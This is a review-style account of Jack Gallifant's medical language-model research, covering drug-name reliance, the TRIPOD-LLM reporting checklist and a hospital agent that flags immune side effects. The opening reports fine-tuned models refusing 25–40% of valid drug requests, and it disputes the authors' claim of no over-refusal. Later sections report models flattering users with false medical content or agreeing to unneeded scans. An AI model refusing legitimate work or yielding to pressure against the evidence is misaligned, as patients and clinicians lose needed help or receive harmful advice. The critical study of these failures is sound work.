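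A model that refuses everything would also do well on these tests. To check for this, the team wrote 20 reasonable requests, including ten based on real drug recalls. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama-3-8B with 12. Even so, the team reported that fine-tuning "did not lead to over-rejection", because the models mostly complied and explained their refusals.

The results don't support that claim. GPT-4o-mini refused a quarter of valid requests and the other model two-fifths, both more than before fine-tuning. Even if the model explains its refusal, a pharmacist who needs a recall notice still doesn't get one. The test used only 20 requests, so GPT-4o-mini's true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Scores on ten general benchmarks hardly changed, but most of those test whether a model can answer questions rather than how readily it refuses.

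In a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), Bitterman called for more emphasis on harmlessness in health care "even if it comes at the expense of helpfulness". Accepting this trade-off is a better defence of fine-tuning than claiming it has no drawbacks, but it does not settle how many valid requests a hospital should let a model refuse.

### KScope and sparse autoencoders

Both drug-name studies depend on judging a model's knowledge, and a single answer isn't enough to do that. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked each question 100 times in 20 different wordings and used statistical tests to sort the answers into five patterns: consistently right, consistently wrong, split between answers that included the right one, split between wrong answers, or random. Gallifant was third of six authors on the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025. Nine models were consistently right less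 often on two medical datasets than on two general ones. Giving them a text that contained the evidence helped on all four, but least on a set of cancer treatment comparisons. The features that made a text effective were also different when a model was consistently wrong, so a method that resolves inconsistent answers may not correct consistently wrong ones.

Another approach is to examine a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder converts the lists of numbers inside an LLM into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each stands for something a person can recognise. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such features from Google's Gemma 2 models to detect toxic text, harmful requests and attempts to get round safety rules. A simple classifier that recorded only whether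 each feature was on or off reached F1 scores above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and often beat classifiers based on word counts or the model's raw activity. Training on English toxicity data also worked for other languages, though less well than training on data in the language itself. The team noted that other researchers had found these features no better than simpler methods for steering a model's behaviour. None of the team's classification tasks was medical.

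### Drug names in newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in the RABBITS and sycophancy studies. Later research still finds that models rely on drug names, but it suggests a somewhat different cause. Generic names often have endings that show a drug's class, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to meaningless stems to invent drugs such as "dimicillin". They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and two versions of the open model Olmo 3. The models were more likely to treat an invented drug as real when its name had a real ending than when the whole name was nonsense.

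Mo and colleagues then measured how much of a model's response to the names of 653 real drugs came from the ending alone. Suppose a model gives the correct definition a probability of 80% for the real name, 20% for a wholly invented name, and 65% for an invented stem with the real ending. The real name adds 60 points and the ending alone adds 45, so the ending's score is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. They calculated a similar score for the stem and attributed the rest to the name as a whole, which they took as a sign of knowledge about that drug.

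Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) summarises the results for the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. For 51–59% of the drugs, depending on the type of question, the model responded to the real name much as it did to an invented one. For another 12–18%, it relied mainly on the name's ending. Relying on the ending can cause errors, as when the model described antazoline using facts about naphazoline.

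Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo, also reports that the model relied more on name endings for drugs that were rarer in its training text. In the underlying paper, this link appeared only in the multiple-choice questions and was weak (correlation −0.21). More consistently, the model showed slightly more drug-specific knowledge for common names. The detailed analysis covered only small open models because it needs probabilities that many commercial developers don't release.

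These findings suggest another reason for the fall in RABBITS scores. Lisinopril's ending marks it as a blood-pressure drug of a particular class, but its brand name, Zestril, contains no such clue. A model that relied on the ending would do worse after the swap even if the exam question wasn't in its training data. Mo and colleagues didn't test brand names, so this is still a hypothesis.

The same reliance on names appears outside Western medicine. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* that models often guessed the ingredients of Chinese medicines by reading their names literally. Letting a model consult the official Chinese drug reference raised its accuracy at checking ingredient lists from about 50% to 82%.

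Gaps in training text can matter even when a drug's name stays the same. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) found that Wikipedia and research abstracts mention what a drug treats about twice as often as who must avoid it. From the smallest to the largest of five Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose by 18.3 points on a drug's uses but by only 5 points on the conditions that make it dangerous. When given a passage that stated the facts, the models used both kinds equally well. For drug safety questions, looking up the official label is therefore more promising than relying on what a larger model has memorized.

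There is less evidence on how the strongest current models handle brand names. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 wrongly answered that Prednisone Intensol was not an approved brand of prednisone, but one case can't show how common such errors are. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that models change which drug name they use depending on the user. Among answers that named the antidepressant sertraline, 16.5% of those written for clinicians used the brand name Zoloft, compared with 35.3% of those for patients. Two other drugs showed the same pattern. None of these studies repeated the RABBITS swap on the latest models. Since GPT-4o already lost fewer points than most of the open models, the drop in scores may now be small.

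Sycophancy remains a problem. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 19 models for care they did not need. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52% of requests for a head scan. Results from one kind of request, such as the letters about drug names, could therefore be a very poor guide to how a model responds to other kinds. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) put models under increasing pressure over ten patient records. Larger models resisted much better than small ones, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still gave in occasionally.

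## Reporting rules, a hospital AI agent and current roles, 2025 and 2026

Many medical papers that test a language model don't say which version the researchers used or what they asked it, so nobody can repeat the test. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, sets out what such papers should disclose. Gallifant is the first of its 25 authors and Bitterman is the last.

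### Why language models needed their own checklist

The original TRIPOD checklist dates from 2015 and covers prediction models like those in Gallifant's ventilation review. Its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, added guidance for machine learning. Both suit a model built for one task, such as estimating a patient's risk of death.

The same LLM can summarise a letter in one study and suggest a diagnosis in the next without retraining. Its answer may change with the wording of the request (the prompt) or from one run to the next. The older checklists had no items on prompts or on the human ratings used in training.

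Free text is also harder to score than a prediction. Many automated scores measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference text. If the reference is "stop taking warfarin" and the model's output is "start taking warfarin", two of the three words match but the advice is the opposite. Human raters would notice this error, but they often disagree about less obvious ones, so readers need to know who the raters were and how often they agreed.

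### How the experts chose the items

Gallifant and Bitterman drafted the first list of items, which a steering group and expert panel expanded to 64. They then ran a shortened Delphi process, a method in which experts answer anonymously, usually over several rounds, until they broadly agree. Of the 56 people invited, 26 completed the survey, rating each item on a four-point scale from "can be omitted" to "essential". Gallifant and Bitterman chaired online meetings in April 2024 to settle the list, focusing on items that fewer than half of respondents had rated essential.

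This was a weak basis for an international standard. The paper describes only one survey round, and the first meeting took place the day before the survey closed. Of the 23 respondents who gave a location, 14 were in North America and none was in Africa. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that working so quickly may have limited the range of opinions and the strength of the consensus.

The final checklist has 19 main items, divided into 50 sub-items. Every study must report 32 of the sub-items, and the rest depend on its design and task. For example, researchers must say whether patients helped to plan the study if they test a model in a working clinic, but not if they test it on exam questions. A website shows authors only the items that apply to their study.

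The team also planned to keep revising the checklist. A panel would meet every three months to consider public comments and new research, and could change, merge, split or retire items. The current version is on the website rather than in the journal article.

### Applying the checklist to a study

Suppose a hospital tests whether a commercial LLM can rewrite discharge summaries in plain English. The researchers run 200 summaries through the model, and two nurses rate the results.

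Under item 6a, the researchers must give the model's name, version and last training date, because "ChatGPT" could mean any of a dozen systems. Items 9a and 9b cover how they wrote the prompt and what data they used to develop it. If they kept adjusting the prompt until it worked well on the same 200 summaries, their result will overstate how well the model performs on new ones.

Item 7d requires the researchers to report the nurses' qualifications and instructions, and how often the nurses agreed. Item 19d requires the researchers to say how much human oversight they intend. An error rate that is tolerable when a doctor checks every summary could be dangerous if the hospital sends the summaries straight to patients.

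Item 5c, on the dates of the oldest and newest text used to develop and test the model, would be harder to satisfy. These dates help readers judge the risk of data contamination, but the developer may never have published them. In that case the researchers can say that the information is unavailable. The guideline applies to the people who study a model and not to the company that built it, so it can't solve the problem that Gallifant and his fellow reviewers had raised about GPT-4.

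### Whether authors comply

Reporting was poor when the guideline appeared. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 246 radiology papers published from late November 2022 to the end of 2024. All of them named the model, but only 27.6% gave its exact version, 41.1% gave the full prompts, and 22.8% said how many times the researchers had asked the model each question.

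Suh and colleagues also compared papers from before and after 25 July 2024, when Gallifant and his co-authors posted a preprint, *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*. The share of papers with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, and nothing else they measured changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence about the guideline's effect, because the later papers all came out before the journal version, and many were probably written before the preprint was posted.

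Unger, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, applied the checklist to 23 kidney studies and found frequent gaps in the reporting of data handling and prompts. But they ran their search four days before the preprint appeared, so none of the 23 studies could have followed it. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight chatbot studies. None gave its prompts in full, and only one referred to TRIPOD-LLM.

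Some researchers use the TRIPOD-LLM guideline. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, for example, states that it follows the guideline. There is still no good before-and-after test of whether TRIPOD-LLM has improved reporting.

Experience with older checklists suggests that any improvement in reporting will be slow. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that 53 studies reported, on average, 34% of what TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI required. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* found that reporting in 21,041 trial articles had improved steadily but incompletely since the introduction of CONSORT, the equivalent checklist for trials. Gallifant and colleagues want journals to enforce TRIPOD-LLM when authors submit papers, which would probably improve reporting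 more than voluntary use.

A more basic objection is that a fully reported study can still be a bad one. The researchers in the discharge summary example could disclose that they had adjusted their prompt on the test data, which would help readers spot the flaw, but their result would be just as inflated. The guideline itself states that the checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool". Unger and colleagues used a separate tool to assess bias, as Gallifant had in his review of mechanical ventilation.

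### The irAE-Agent

TRIPOD-LLM does not cover whether a model remains reliable in daily use. Gallifant worked on that problem at Mass General Brigham, where he helped build the irAE-Agent, an AI agent in which a language model uses tools and data to carry out a multi-step task. *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and what it took to put it into use.

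The agent looks for immune-related adverse events (irAEs) in patients taking immune checkpoint inhibitors, the cancer drugs that cause them. An irAE can affect almost any organ and may begin weeks or months after treatment. The evidence is often scattered through doctors' notes, where a search of coded data would miss it. The agent works in four steps:

1. At 5 a.m. each day, a program collects new notes on patients who have had at least one infusion of these drugs in the past 12 months.
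2. An OpenAI model, reached through a private connection, searches the notes for evidence of an irAE.
3. The model proposes a severity grade on the standard scale for side effects of cancer treatment, which runs from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). It gives its reasons and the passages that support them.
4. A member of the research team checks the result against the notes and makes the final decision.

The automated steps take less than 30 minutes, and the system logs each one. Its first use is in research, where staff have to register patients with an irAE in a biobank, a store of samples for future studies, within 96 hours. The team had planned to process notes as doctors wrote them, but dropped this because a daily run was fast enough and much simpler.

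The team first spent about six months building a set of reliably labelled notes to test the agent. Two people labelled each note, and an oncologist settled disagreements. Research coordinators then tried the agent on old records. After that, it ran for three months in "silent mode", in which the team checked its alerts but did not pass them on to other clinicians.

| Measure | Minimum required | Test on labelled notes | 12-week test on new notes |
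|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.84 | Not given |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Median time to alert | Under 2 days | Not applicable | 24 hours |
| Human reviewer disagreed | Under 10% | Not applicable | 2% |

Sensitivity is another name for recall. F1 combines recall and precision into one score, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, giving rare and common categories equal weight.

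If 100 notes record an irAE, a sensitivity of 0.84 means that the agent finds 84 and misses 16. With a precision of 0.95, it also raises about four false alarms. It is therefore better at avoiding false alarms than at finding every case. Human review does more to correct false alarms than missed cases, because a reviewer who sees only the flagged notes will never see a missed case. Another note on the same patient might reveal the case, unless that note is just as vague.

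When the agent misses a case, the biobank loses a sample. The hospital is also considering using the agent for triage in a clinic that treats these side effects, where a miss could delay treatment for someone with an inflamed heart or lung. The minimum sensitivity of 0.75 would allow the agent to miss one case in four. That minimum seems too low for triage unless doctors keep looking for cases in the usual way.

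The 2% disagreement rate is weak evidence that the agent detects irAEs well. If five notes in 100 recorded an irAE, an agent that never flagged anything would disagree with the reviewer on 5% of notes and would pass the team's test. The guide doesn't report how common irAEs were in the notes. The 12-week F1 is more informative. It rose while precision fell slightly, which suggests sensitivity improved.

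Running the agent costs about $2 per 100 notes, so a hospital that processed 1,000 notes a day would pay roughly $7,300 a year. That figure doesn't depend on how many cases the agent misses, and it excludes the cost of staff to check the results and maintain the system. According to the guide, even a basic hospital set-up for such tools costs about $600,000 to $1 million a year, including salaries, though several projects could share it.

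### What the field guide found

Katherine Kellogg, a professor of management at MIT Sloan, studies how organisations adopt AI. She, Gallifant and Bitterman conceived the study behind the field guide. Between June and August 2025, she and Gallifant interviewed 21 people, of whom eight were technical staff, eight worked in operations and five were clinicians. Gallifant wrote the first draft.

The team estimates that prompts and model development took less than 20% of the effort, and that five other tasks took the rest.

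The first task was data integration, which meant getting the right notes to the model securely. The hospital's central database split notes into two-line pieces and removed their formatting, which affected how the notes looked to reviewers. Security approvals could take months.

Validation, the second task, was ongoing because developers updated their models about once a month, and each update could change the agent's answers. The agent also made unsupported links, such as attributing a symptom to immunotherapy when the note had not mentioned the treatment. Staff had to read notes manually to find such errors.

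The team also had to show economic value. Saving a clinician 10% of the time spent on a task does not cut its cost by 10%, because the hospital still pays the same salary. The guide advises developers to explain what staff will do with the saved time, and to make the case to the managers who can block a project.

The fourth task was monitoring drift, a gradual change in the model's behaviour or in the notes it reads. The team proposed keeping the same model version, retesting it every week on the same labelled notes, and raising an alert if F1 fell by 5% or more. Keeping the same version addresses the GPT-4 reviewers' worry about models that change after testing. But the team was still introducing these checks when it wrote the guide, so there is no evidence yet that they catch problems in time.

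The last task was governance, which mostly meant deciding in advance who was responsible for what. For example, a hospital board had to approve the acceptable error rate, and the lead oncologist was accountable for which data the agent could use.

The guide's advice is specific enough for another hospital to use, but its evidence comes from one large, well-funded hospital group that already had a central database and secure cloud systems. All 21 interviewees had worked on the project or the systems behind it, and Gallifant was both a developer and an interviewer, so they knew the work well but were judging their own project. The methods section mentions no time records, so the 80/20 split is best read as an informed estimate. A hospital without a central database might spend even more of its effort on data.

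In *5 'heavy lifts' of deploying AI agents*, an undated MIT Sloan article online by June 2026, Walsh quotes Kellogg as saying that the system is as accurate as coordinators reviewing charts, and more consistent. The field guide doesn't include a direct comparison to support this. Neither source reports whether patients received treatment sooner or had better outcomes. This lack of outcome data is typical of the field. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a review published in November, found that most evidence on such systems still came from technical tests and prototypes, with few forward-looking studies in routine care.

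### Current roles and research aims

Gallifant appears to have left academic research for industry. Walsh describes him as an AI engineer at Phare Health and a former postdoctoral fellow at Harvard Medical School, but doesn't say when he moved. His Harvard biography still listed him as a fellow in August 2026, but its wording had not changed since November 2025, so it is probably out of date.

Phare Health makes software that reads a patient's full hospital record and works out the billing codes, with the evidence for each one. HIT Consultant (2025) reported on 14 October that R1, a company that manages billing for hospitals, was buying the firm. R1 said the Phare team would join its research laboratory, R37. A later Phare Health job advertisement, *AI/ML Engineer*, describes the company as part of R1. Like the irAE-Agent, Phare Health's software draws conclusions from long records and shows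 the supporting passages. No public source describes Gallifant's projects there.

Two other claims, both from an aggregated career profile, are unconfirmed: a doctorate at Maastricht University under Hugo Aerts, from 2024 to 2026, and a TED talk. Aerts co-authored the field guide, but it lists only Mass General Brigham and Harvard as Gallifant's affiliations.

According to his Harvard biography, Gallifant wants to build medical knowledge into LLMs so that they reason better about patients, and to make them reliable for different populations. He also wants benchmarks that measure both a model's accuracy and how well it transfers from one health system to another.

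The biography calls part of this work "AI alignment". In AI safety research, the term usually means making a system pursue the goals that people intend, including when it is capable enough to deceive them. Gallifant uses it more broadly, for keeping medical AI in line with doctors' expertise, ethical standards and changes in clinical practice. A model that gave outdated treatment advice would be misaligned in his sense even if it followed every instruction. The two meanings overlap in the sycophancy study, where models followed users' requests and produced false medical information. According to Walsh, Gallifant now focuses on building advanced AI agents for health care.
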